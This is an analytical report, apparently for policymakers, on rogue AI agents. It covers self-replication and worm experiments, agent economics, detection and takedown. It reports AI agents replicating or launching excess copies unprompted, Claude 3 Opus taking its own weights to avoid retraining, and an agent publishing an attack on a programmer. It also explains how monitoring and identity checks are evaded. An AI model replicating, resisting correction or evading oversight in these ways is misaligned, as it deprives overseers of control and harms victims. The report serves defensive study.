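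Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the whole process but gave the agents access to the target. They asked 32 systems to copy themselves, ten times each, and 11 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Uuk and colleagues treated these two lines of work as conflicting when they rated the evidence "speculative", but the results are compatible, because an agent can be good at installing itself on a machine it can already access and bad at gaining that access.

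Two experiments from the second half of the period are more directly relevant to stolen computing power. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) driven by an open-weight model. The researchers released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. After seven days, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them, or 61.8%. Only 44% of individual break-in attempts worked, but copies kept returning to machines where earlier attempts had failed.

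The worm took about five days to reach half the network, which is slow for a worm and gives defenders some time. Growth was roughly linear at first, whereas a constant copying rate would have made it exponential. The average copy therefore reproduced more slowly as the worm spread, perhaps because the copies shared processors and were running out of easy targets. Every machine had at least one weakness and none had antivirus software or an active firewall, so the 61.8% is no guide to how far such a worm would get in a well-run company. In the main experiments, the model's computing power came from a shared pool. In a separate test, the worm managed to set up its own model on a new machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

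Anthropic's researchers then tested whether a replicating agent needs expensive processors. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) ran small models on cheap household devices. A 9-billion-parameter model, acting as the agent, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which suggests that a replicator could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole process and reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Zhou and Freeman estimated in October that small models would reach the same level by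 the end of 2026.

To run a model with 26 billion parameters, the researchers had to spread it over 15 television boxes at about $55 each, and it ran slowly. A thief would not pay the $825, but would have to take over 15 devices to get one slow agent. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the trials were "engineered to succeed". The researchers started the agents with their own software, instructed them to spread, and used target machines that required no password. His objection weakens the claim that such agents are only months away, but does less to weaken the finding that cheap devices can run a capable model. That finding removes one reason to think that rogue agents will stay in data centres.

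### The agent's budget

An agent that pays its own way can make only as many copies as it can afford. If it spends everything left after its running costs on new copies, its copying rate is

b = (weekly income − weekly rent) / cost of founding a copy

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent earns $370 a week and pays $350 of it to rent computing power. Setting up a copy takes $200, which includes expenses such as opening accounts, a deposit and failed attempts. The agent has $20 left each week, so b is 20/200, or 0.1 copies a week, and it needs ten weeks to save up for one copy. If it steals its computing power instead, it keeps the whole $370, and b rises to 1.85.

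The population grows whenever the copying rate exceeds the removal rate, so defenders have to remove agents before they have made an average of one copy each. This gives defenders ten weeks at a copying rate of 0.1 per week, and 3.8 days at a rate of 1.85 per week.

The rent of $350 works out at $2.08 an hour, just above the $1–2 an hour that Palisade gives for renting an A100. Varying the rent within the range of real prices makes a large difference, even with income fixed at $370 and the founding cost at $200.

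| Computing power | Rent per week | Copies per agent per week | Average time defenders have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two H100s at $5 an hour | $840 | None, since the agent can't pay | No limit |
| Illustrative case | $350 | 0.1 | 10 weeks |
| One A100 at $2 an hour | $336 | 0.17 | 6 weeks |
| One A100 at $1 an hour | $168 | 1.01 | 7 days |
| Stolen | $0 | 1.85 | 3.8 days |

When an agent barely covers its rent, small changes in income greatly affect how fast it copies itself. Another $20 a week would double its copying rate, while $20 less would stop it copying. Cheaper computing also speeds up copying. At the removal rate of 0.5 used earlier, the population starts to grow without limit once rent falls below $270 a week, or $1.61 an hour, even if the agents become no more capable. Some of today's prices are already below that level.

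Sharing a server could also reduce each agent's rent. In the worm experiment, machines without a suitable processor relied on machines that had one. If five agents shared a $350 server and each still earned $370, the copying rate would be 1.5. They might earn less, though, because the shared model would respond more slowly.

Other costs slow copying. If only a third of attempts to set up a copy succeed and each failure costs as much as a success, a copy costs $600. The copying rate with stolen computing power then falls from 1.85 to 0.62, and defenders have about 11 days. An agent also can't reinvest money that its operator takes. Most criminals presumably want to spend their profits, so many of their agents may hardly copy themselves, and the number of these agents will depend mainly on how many the criminals launch.

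An agent that steals computing power instead of renting it can copy itself without giving up profit. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each additional infection at zero, and their worm could spread without earning any money. The supply of vulnerable machines determines how fast such agents copy themselves, so higher rents or frozen payment accounts would make little difference.

The copying rate of 1.85 per week for agents that steal their computing power may be close to what researchers expect. It implies a doubling time of 2.6 days if nobody removes any agents, and Zhou and Freeman think that a population on household devices would double over a matter of days. Palisade cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Even if removal followed immediately, the removal rate would be just under 0.5 per week, which is enough to contain agents that rent their computing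 power at $2 an hour but far too low to contain agents that steal it. However, the 10-day figure comes from a 2024 report on ordinary intrusions, and a worm that scans whole networks may be easier to notice.

### What an agent can earn

Income is the least reliable figure in the budget, because good data on what agents earn without human partners are lacking. Revenue figures for criminal groups that use AI would be a poor substitute, since people in those groups choose the victims, answer awkward questions and move the money. An agent working alone would have to do all of this itself or pay somebody to do it. Victims' losses are also a poor substitute, because the criminal keeps only part of what the victim loses.

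An agent could earn $370 a week by defrauding two people of $185 each. If it approached 1,000 people a week, it would have to deceive one in 500. That doesn't seem difficult for an agent that can write fluently in many languages and never tires, but collecting and keeping the money may be harder than the deception.

Income would also vary between agents, which makes average income a poor predictor of growth. An agent that found only one victim a week could not pay $350 in rent, while one that found three would earn $555 and could make about one copy a week. If half the agents found one victim and half found three, average income would still be $370, but the average copying rate would be 0.51 a week instead of 0.1, because the unsuccessful agents can't make fewer than zero copies. The unsuccessful agents would soon lose their servers, and if skill passed from an agent to its copies, most of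 the remaining agents would be good at fraud.

There is better evidence that AI lowers the cost of attacks. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which Claude carried out 80–90% of the operations and humans stepped in at only four to six decision points. If human labour fell by the same proportion, each campaign would need a tenth to a fifth as much of it as before. The financial savings may be smaller, because the remaining human work could be the most skilled and expensive part.

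Cheaper labour changes who is worth attacking. Guan and colleagues point out that tailoring an attack to a victim used to require experts, so attackers concentrated on valuable targets, while cheap automated attacks worked only on people or machines with a particular weakness. An agent can tailor each attempt without an expert. The same reasoning applies to fraud. If a personalised scam costs $500 of human time, a scammer who steals $185 loses money, but the same theft is profitable when the scam costs a few dollars of computing. AI could therefore increase the number of rogue agents even if each scam brings in no more money than before.

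### Whether agents replicate unprompted

In nearly all the tests above, researchers told the agents to copy themselves. The evidence is mixed on whether agents would do so without being told, which matters mainly for how many rogue agents arise from legitimate uses.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, told agents to keep an online service available while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. The instructions did not mention replication. Of the 21 model configurations tested, 18 launched additional copies of the service in at least some runs, and seven sometimes moved it to a separate deployment that the shutdowns did not affect. Claude Sonnet 4 launched copies in every run and exceeded three copies in 90% of them.

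Starting more copies is a normal way to keep a service available, so doing so is weak evidence of any drive to survive. A system administrator with the same instructions might have done something similar. Starting too many is more worrying, since it means that an agent can overuse resources while pursuing a legitimate goal. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do this more or less often.

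In other experiments, agents have copied themselves when given a reason to. Pan and colleagues saw some agents do so during an unrelated task after learning that humans intended to shut them down. Palisade cites an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model had an opportunity to take its own parameters, it did so in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. These results show that a particular situation can trigger copying, but not how often that situation arises outside a laboratory.

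Palisade reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although the models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The lack of attempts is some reassurance about models up to 2025, but it is weaker evidence about later agents, which developers train to pursue longer tasks. An agent that can't finish a long task if somebody shuts it down has a practical reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody intended to give it one.

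A population can also grow without spontaneous replication. In Palisade's three-step chain, a human gave the instruction once and the agents passed it on. Training models not to replicate spontaneously could reduce the number of legitimate agents that go rogue, but it would do little to slow a population whose first member had instructions to spread.

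## Finding rogue agents among legitimate ones

Defenders can't remove an agent until somebody notices it, so detection time limits the removal rate. Rogue agents are hard to notice because they are rare and use the same models, servers and payment cards as a vast number of legitimate agents. Each company that deals with an agent also sees only part of what it does.

### Who sees what

The developer of a hosted model can see the most, because every request and reply passes through its servers. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitoring as examining an agent's actions and outputs, and explains that worrying behaviour can trigger automatic safeguards or a human review. But some developers let business customers turn off logging, according to *Signals in the Noise*. Records are also little use if nobody reads them promptly, and there was a delay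 before anyone noticed the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

A compute provider sees how many processors a customer rents, when they run and where their traffic goes, but usually not what the work is for. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called monitoring traffic to the companies that host models "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The argument was that a frontier model needs at least eight to sixteen processors and few companies run such models, so an agent that depends on a frontier model has to send each step of its reasoning to one of those companies. This argument looks weaker now than in June, when the paper came out. Palisade's replicating agents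 needed only one or two processors, and Zhou and Freeman later ran a model on television boxes. Monitoring this traffic would miss agents that run their own model. For agents that use a hosted model, volume alone is a poor signal because much legitimate software sends the same kind of traffic.

Payment firms can see who pays whom. *Signals in the Noise* estimates that a very active agent could use about $75 of model output a day, which a card company could easily mistake for a small firm's software bill. Unusual billing can support a suspicion based on other evidence, but the paper found little published work on agents' finances. Payment firms are probably better at spotting the proceeds of fraud, since several victims may complain about the same account.

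Victims see the harm, though not always quickly. In the 2025 break-ins covered by the security company Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which it investigated for its clients, organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders alerted them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%. In ransomware cases, attackers announced themselves 44% of the time because they wanted a payment. An agent that quietly uses a stolen server has no such reason to reveal itself.

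Victims may never learn that an agent was responsible. According to one practitioner cited in *Signals in the Noise*, security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI because it makes no difference to stopping the attack. That is sensible for the victim, but it leaves everyone else without the data to estimate how many rogue agents there are.

### Decoys

Outside researchers can set up honeypots, which are decoy servers or services with no legitimate users. Almost anyone who breaks into one is an attacker, so honeypots raise few false alarms. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used them to look for AI agents among ordinary attackers, partly by measuring how quickly each attacker responded.

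Newer decoys try to identify the model behind an attacking agent. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built services that get the agent to write something, then compared the text with samples from known models. They picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time and, in a separate test, the right scaffold out of four in 92% of runs. But they chose from a fixed list, and a real attacker might use a model that isn't on it. Knowing the model tells defenders which developer to contact, but it won't help anyone switch off an open-weight model.

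Decoys also seem cheap to run. *Honeyval* (2026) reports tests in which decoys driven by a language model kept most attacking agents busy for longer than scripted decoys did, and in most pairings the decoy cost less to run than the agent attacking it. However, a decoy catches only agents that attack computers and happen to find it, so an agent that defrauds pensioners by email may never encounter one.

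### Open-source intelligence

Open-source intelligence means collecting and analysing publicly available information. Journalists and intelligence agencies use it to track people who don't want to be found. In June 2026, *Signals in the Noise* proposed using it to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed 14 practitioners and listed 12 traces that such a system might leave. They want an international monitoring network that is independent of AI developers and has long-term funding from outside the industry.

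Only two of the 12 traces got high ratings for both feasibility and value. One is conversations or command-line records that users post online when an AI system behaves badly. The other is output out of proportion to the task, such as very sophisticated work towards a trivial goal. Unexpected copying across servers, the trace that matters most for self-replication, got a low feasibility rating. That rating would rise to high only if regulators gave investigators access to private data. One interviewee thought companies were "deeply unlikely" to share such data voluntarily.

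The proposal excludes agents that people deliberately use to cause harm, so it doesn't cover most criminals' agents. The researchers also accept that nobody can detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public information alone. A security engineer they interviewed said of years of attempts to automatically flag unusual behaviour on servers that "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written descriptions of known threats had worked better, but nobody can write one for a kind of agent that has not yet appeared.

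The proposal as a whole is untested. The researchers knew of no confirmed loss-of-control incident to test it on when they wrote it. That changed over the summer, when IST rated the incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute at Level 2 on its 0-to-5 scale. But not all of these incidents were found through public data. Anthropic found incidents by searching its own transcripts, and the AI Security Institute noticed its test agent using Tor.

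One part of the proposal has had a large trial. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 in which users shared evidence of AI systems deceiving them or defying instructions. They collected 3,391,950 posts. A cheap AI model discarded the 94.6% that looked irrelevant, leaving 183,420. A stronger model scored these out of nine, and 895 scored five or more. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

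Two experts also scored 52 of the posts to check the model's scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and the model agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. This is encouraging, but the trial couldn't measure what share of all incidents the method catches, because nobody knows how many there were. Screenshots can also be fake. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the lowest qualifying score, so most were probably much milder than anything this report would call rogue behavior. The only incident to score eight involved an agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

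The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure. The original study counted 319 in the month to 12 March. If the method has stayed the same, reports fell by roughly half in the spring before rising again, so a single month's change is weak evidence of a trend. Public posts are more useful for learning of incidents quickly, because they can appear within minutes, whereas the EU's AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident.

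In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies quickly tightened restrictions after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose that 10 million agents are running and 1,000 of them are rogue. A detector catches 95% of the rogue agents and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. One sweep then flags 950 rogue agents and 99,990 legitimate ones, or about 101,000 in total. If an analyst who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each alert, each review costs $10 and the sweep costs about $1 million, or roughly $1,060 per rogue agent found.

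In the earlier model, removing an agent costs $1,000 and each agent does $2,000 of harm per week. At those figures, finding and removing an agent costs about as much as a week of its harm, though small changes in the detector greatly affect the cost. The sweep is therefore worth paying for if the agents it finds would otherwise have stayed at large for more than about a week.

| Case | Alerts that people review | Rogue agents found | Cost of the sweep | Cost per rogue agent found |
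|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100,940 | 950 | $1.01 million | $1,063 |
| False-alarm rate down to 0.1% | 10,949 | 950 | $109,000 | $115 |
| Automatic second check added | 5,855 | 855 | $69,000 | $80 |
| Catches 99%, but wrongly flags 2% | 200,970 | 990 | $2.01 million | $2,030 |
| Only 100 rogue agents | 100,094 | 95 | $1.00 million | $10,536 |

The second check in the table costs $0.10 per alert. It forwards 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, which cuts the total cost by about $940,000 but misses 95 more rogue agents. That saves about $9,900 for each extra agent missed. The check is worth using if a typical missed agent does $2,000 of harm before the next sweep, but not if it might do $500,000. The check also has to use different evidence from the original detector. If both respond to the same harmless behavior, such as running all night, the second check will clear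 very few of the false alerts.

Making the detector more sensitive is expensive. In the fourth row, the detector finds 40 more rogue agents for another $1 million, or about $25,000 each.

As the last row shows, if prevention removes 90% of the rogue agents, the sweep costs almost as much as before, and each one found costs ten times as much. A government might reasonably respond by sweeping less often, but it would then be slower to notice if prevention began to fail.

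Real searches already work in stages. Shaffer Shane and colleagues filtered the posts they collected with a cheap model and then a stronger one. At $10 a post, human review would have cost $33.9 million for the whole collection, $1.8 million for the posts that passed the cheap model, and about $9,000 for the 895 left at the end. The researchers told the cheap model to keep anything doubtful and the stronger one to be conservative. This order is sensible because false alarms matter less when the check is cheap. Anthropic's search of its transcripts also began with a broad scan.

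### Shutting down the wrong agent

A company could save the cost of reviews by shutting down every agent its detector flags. In the starting case, this would stop 99,990 legitimate agents. If each wrongful shutdown costs the user $50 in lost work, users lose about $5 million in total, five times the cost of the reviews. Automatic shutdown is cheaper than review only if a mistake costs the user less than about $10.

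Reviews take time, however, and 950 rogue agents do about $271,000 of harm a day at the earlier rate. If reviews take a day, the break-even cost of a mistake rises to about $13. Pausing a flagged agent until somebody has looked at it may be a good compromise, since most users would lose much less from an hour's pause than from a closed account. The effect depends on the agent's job, though, and a pause that hardly matters when an agent sorts holiday photos could be serious when it schedules ambulances.

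Repeated sweeps can flag many legitimate agents by mistake. If a detector runs weekly and flags a random 1% of legitimate agents each time, it will flag about 41% of them at least once in a year. The company running the detector pays for the reviews, while its customers bear much of the cost of wrongful shutdowns. The company may therefore shut down too many agents, unless customers can easily leave for a competitor.

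### How long detection takes

Measured detection times come mostly from break-ins by human attackers. Mandiant found that the median intrusion in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was nine days when organisations found the intrusion themselves and 25 when outsiders told them. It was 122 days for espionage, and also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. The IT workers are a useful comparison for agents that infiltrate an organisation, because both use access that the organisation granted.

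The table shows the populations that the earlier model gives for these times, with the same inflow of 100 a week and copying rate of 0.1, if agents are removed as soon as they are detected.

| Median detection time | Removal rate per week | Rogue agents at large |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 0.54 | 228 |
| 14 days | 0.35 | 406 |
| 25 days | 0.19 | 1,063 |
| 122 days | 0.04 | No stable level |

Helping victims notice intrusions themselves could therefore help a great deal. But the data cover only intrusions that someone found and Mandiant investigated, so the typical time for all intrusions may be longer. Agents may also be easier or harder to notice than human intruders. An agent that attacks hundreds of machines in an afternoon is probably easier to notice than a patient spy.

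Good figures are harder to find on workload than on time. Mandiant bases its report on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Reviewing the alerts from one sweep in the starting case would take about 16,800 hours, so 30 sweeps would take about as many hours as those investigations. A weekly sweep would need about 420 full-time analysts.

Analysts can't safely set aside the minor alerts either. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and hand their access to another group. Mandiant found that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It recommends treating routine malware alerts as urgent, which adds to the workload, and analysing related alerts together, which reduces it. Attacks by agents also add to the workload. Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called them "the new normal". Two weeks later, in *CTO at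 NCSC Summary*, Whitehouse (2026) warned that organisations need strong discipline to avoid "being overwhelmed by the volume, intensity and duration" of such attacks.

### Fixed costs and growing ones

Some detection costs stay the same however many agents there are. Somebody has to build the detector, keep it up to date and employ people who understand it. The cost of reviews depends on the number of alerts, so in the starting case the cost of a sweep is

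fixed cost + $10 × (1% of legitimate agents + 95% of rogue agents)

Legitimate agents account for most of this sum. Going from 100 rogue agents to 10,000 raises the cost of reviews only from $1.00 million to $1.09 million, so the earlier model's assumption that the cost of detection does not depend on the number of rogue agents is roughly right. But if the number of legitimate agents doubles, the cost of reviews doubles too, even if the number of rogue agents does not grow. To keep that cost steady, developers of detectors have to halve the false-alarm rate every time the number of legitimate agents doubles.

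Storing records also costs more as agents do more. Mandiant considers the standard 90-day retention period for logs too short, since intrusions involving one stealthy program lasted 393 days on average. Keeping logs that long would take more than four times as much storage.

The cost of decoys grows little with the number of legitimate agents, because those agents have little reason to visit them. It depends on how many decoys defenders run and how many attackers visit them.

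## Shutting agents down through accounts, servers and payments

Once a rogue agent is found, someone still has to cut off something it depends on, and different companies usually control those things. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played about three of every four people a user could meet. Over two weeks, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to users who had to pay to keep talking. Anthropic could ban the accounts that ran the personas, but it had no power over the apps in Apple's and Google's stores, the operator's servers in Google's cloud, or the outside firms that processed payments. Its only option there was to share what it knew, which it did.

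### From the first report to the operator's return

A takedown usually starts with a report. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The company that gets the report then has to verify it, because criminals can file false reports against competitors or the people investigating them. A developer can read the account's requests, and a bank can compare a complaint with the account's transactions. A compute provider often needs the complainant's records because it can't see what a server is doing. If the agent runs on a hijacked machine, the first task is to find the machine's owner, which may require help from an internet provider.

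The next decision is whether to act immediately or map the rest of the network first. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning each one separately. If each agent does $2,000 of harm a week, as assumed earlier, watching ten agents for another week allows $20,000 of harm. Waiting therefore makes sense only if closing them all together prevents more harm than that.

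Suspension works best when the companies involved act at the same time. If the developer closes the model account on Monday and the host shuts the server on Thursday, the agent has three days to find another model or move its files. The host should disconnect the server and copy its disk before deleting anything, since the disk may hold the list of victims and the addresses of other copies of the agent. Freezing a payment account, rather than closing it and returning the balance, keeps the money available for victims.

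Somebody then has to tell the victims, which is hardest when the account itself was stolen. Many agents reach a hosted model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer, and a thief who copies the key can run an agent at that customer's expense. The developer can cancel the key, but the customer needs a new one. Anthropic found malicious software that stayed on victims' computers and sent each new login to the thieves, so replacing the key achieved nothing unless the computer was also cleaned. For banks, telling a customer can be illegal, because many countries forbid them to reveal that they have reported the customer for suspected money laundering.

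Finally, the operator tries to return, sometimes with replacements already prepared. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which was collecting Claude's answers to train its own models. The traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

### Who may shut down what

| What defenders close | Who can act | On what authority | How quickly |
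|---|---|---|---|
| Model account | The developer | Its terms of service | At once after a decision, though attackers used stolen keys for three weeks in one case and a month in another |
| Rented server | The compute provider | Its terms of service, or a court order | At once after a decision, but providers seldom publish response times |
| Hijacked machine | The owner, or police with legal powers | Ownership, or a warrant | Often slow, because the owner has to learn of the problem first |
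| Domain | The company that registered it, or the one that runs the address system for it | Terms of service, or a court order | Seven days from request to court order in one 2014 case |
| Payment account | The bank or payment firm | Contract, fraud law, or a court order | A freeze can be immediate, but returning money takes longer |

Companies can act quickly on their own services because their customers have agreed to terms that allow it. An outsider generally needs a court order to seize a domain. In the 2014 case, Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for control of 23 domains on 19 June and received it on 26 June. It could then redirect traffic from infected computers to its own server and pass the information to internet providers and emergency response teams for the clean-up. Seizing a domain can help defenders find hijacked machines that they could not have found from outside.

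Courts issue such temporary orders much faster than final judgments. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-18*, Microsoft asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in October 2013 for a permanent order against a botnet operator and obtained it in April 2014. Courts can also act against many sites at once. Crowell & Moring (2024), a law firm that represented Microsoft, reports the seizure of 240 fraudulent websites linked to an Egyptian seller of phishing kits (ready-made tools for stealing passwords).

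Microsoft has used the same approach against people who sell stolen AI access. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that the company discovered the misuse in late July 2024 and sued in December. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a group it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' login details from public sources, used them to enter AI services, altered what the services would do and resold the access. Many buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft first sued ten unnamed people, and a court order allowed it to seize a website central to the business. In February 2025, it named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people in the United States to protect possible criminal investigations.

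The case shows that a company can get a court order before it knows whom it is suing, which would be useful against an agent whose operator is hard to identify. But the case took about 20 weeks to reach court. In that time, a population of agents copying themselves at a rate of 0.1 per week would grow about sevenfold if nobody removed any. Microsoft could presumably cancel stolen keys much sooner than it could seize the website.

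It is less clear how much the lawsuit reduced the trade. After the seizure, Microsoft saw members blaming one another and lawyers' personal details being published, and it took this reaction as a sign of deterrence. However, quarrels in the weeks after a seizure are weak evidence that sales fell. Microsoft's amended complaint also mentions apparently stolen Google keys and a program for relaying requests, which one defendant kept in a public code repository. Seizing a website does not make such a program unavailable. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing a market in which brokers supplied stolen keys to resellers, who replaced each key once they had used it up.

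No single body has authority over everything an agent uses. This is tolerable when an agent runs a small scam and each company can deal with its own part over a few days. It is more serious when an agent copies itself across several countries in an afternoon, because a court order in one country may not bind a host in another.

### What companies disclose

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the largest figure, with 11.4 million accounts banned between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them, about 11%. The number of mistaken bans was 42,000 if every one led to a successful appeal, and about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. The real number is probably well below 1.2 million, since innocent customers have more reason to appeal than scammers with many accounts.

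The total number of banned accounts is very weak evidence about rogue agents, because Anthropic does not break it down by reason. Anthropic can ban people for using Claude from an unsupported country as well as for crime. One operator can also run many accounts. If every banned account had belonged to a pool as large as Alibaba's first one, the 11.4 million accounts would represent only about 2,300 operations.

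More detailed counts are much smaller. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only cases with enough detail to study the attackers' techniques. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts networks instead, with more than 40 disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025, about two a month. One case in the report was a repeat offender, an influence operation probably of Russian origin that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

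A ban by one developer may therefore move an operation without ending it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Anthropic saw employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu give up on one well-protected Claude model and switch to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. If both companies had then banned the accounts, each would have counted a successful disruption.

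Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel, so the three weeks and the month for which attackers used stolen keys are not averages. But they show how long a stolen account can last when the attacker's requests blend in with the owner's. These counts also exclude the accounts that developers missed.

Compute providers, domain companies and payment firms disclose even less about AI agents. It is hard to find useful figures on how many abuse reports they receive about agents or how long they take to respond. Response times matter because, in the earlier model, if each host took another week to act on a report, the removal rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.33 and the population would rise from 250 to about 430. Publishing the median time from report to suspension and the share of banned operators who return would help more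 than publishing another total of closed accounts.

### What it costs to come back

Re-entry cost is what an operator or agent must spend to start again after a takedown. It includes the new account, any identity documents, deposits lost when the old account closed, and the work of setting everything up. An operator who clears $100 a week from accounts that last two weeks earns $200 from each one. Takedowns drive that operator out only if a new account costs more than $200. More generally, the re-entry cost has to exceed

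weekly profit × weeks that an account lasts

Defenders can therefore make it unprofitable for the operator to return by raising the cost of an account or closing accounts sooner. The table shows how several measures affect this operator, again with invented prices. A new email address and phone number cost $20. An identity that passes the provider's check costs $120, and without a shared blocklist the operator can use it at four providers before it becomes worthless.

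| Measures in place | Cost of a new account | Profit from each account |
|---|---|---|
| Email address and phone number only | $20 | $180 |
| Identity check | $50 | $150 |
| Identity check and shared blocklist | $140 | $60 |
| The same, plus a $100 deposit lost on closure | $240 | −$40 |
| Identity check and blocklist, with accounts closed after one week | $140 | −$40 |
| All three measures, two-week accounts, but identities cost $10 and a stolen card pays the deposit | $30 | $170 |

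The identity check alone does little, because the operator buys one identity and uses it for four accounts. A blocklist prevents this reuse. A deposit is attractive because honest customers get it back. At 5% interest, tying up $100 for a year costs them only $5, although some people don't have $100 to spare. The last row shows how quickly stolen identities and cards can defeat all these measures. A provider that accepts a stolen card may even have to refund the cardholder, which makes the deposit another loss.

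Evidence from 2026 suggests that organised criminals can often get through identity checks cheaply. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that used bots to create accounts in bulk on exchanges and marketplaces. The bots filled in sign-up forms, read the confirmation emails, used commercial services to solve CAPTCHAs, and completed automated identity checks. The group saved the verified accounts for later. It also built websites that relayed a real identity check to its victims. When a victim who thought the request was genuine showed their passport, the group captured the approved session. Better detection of forged documents would not have stopped this method, because the documents were real. Anthropic (2025) had already reported services that used AI to create synthetic identities, which combine real and invented details into a person who does not exist.

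AI also reduces the labour of returning after a shutdown. If an operator needs five hours to rebuild a server and values the time at $20 an hour, setup adds $100 to the cost of returning. An agent might do the same work for a few dollars. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt and tested the malware until those products no longer detected it. Someone who steals an API key doesn't need to open an account, so sign-up checks don't affect them.

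Developers have started to share information that could support a blocklist. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the industry body's members signed in March 2025 to share information about potential attackers and technical signs of an attack. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. FDD (2026), a think tank focused on national security, called this a strong first step but argued that wider sharing needs more explicit government oversight. Neither arrangement automatically stops a scammer banned by one company from signing up with another. A common blocklist could do that, but a customer banned by mistake could then lose access to every major model at once.

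Re-entry costs have much less effect on rich operators. An operator who clears $5,000 a week from accounts that last two weeks will keep opening new ones until each costs more than $10,000, which would also drive away almost every honest customer. Alibaba's operation peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, so even an account that lasted one day could be worth opening. Raising re-entry costs will tend to remove small operators first and leave the most profitable ones, who may do most of the harm.

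The savings could still be large. If 60 of the 100 weekly arrivals in the earlier model were banned operators coming back, persuading all of them to quit would save $375,000 a week, at $6,250 each. The longest record of how often operators quit after a shutdown comes from botnets, which have often recovered from takedowns.

### Identifying customers who rent computing power

In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to run programmes to verify the identity of their foreign customers, similar to the "know your customer" checks at banks. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, listed the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final rule appears to have followed.

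The government has since concentrated on China's access to advanced chips. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) makes certain chip exports to China conditional on the recipient screening its remote users. A broader rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Before that rule, renting out computing power remotely did not count as an export (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

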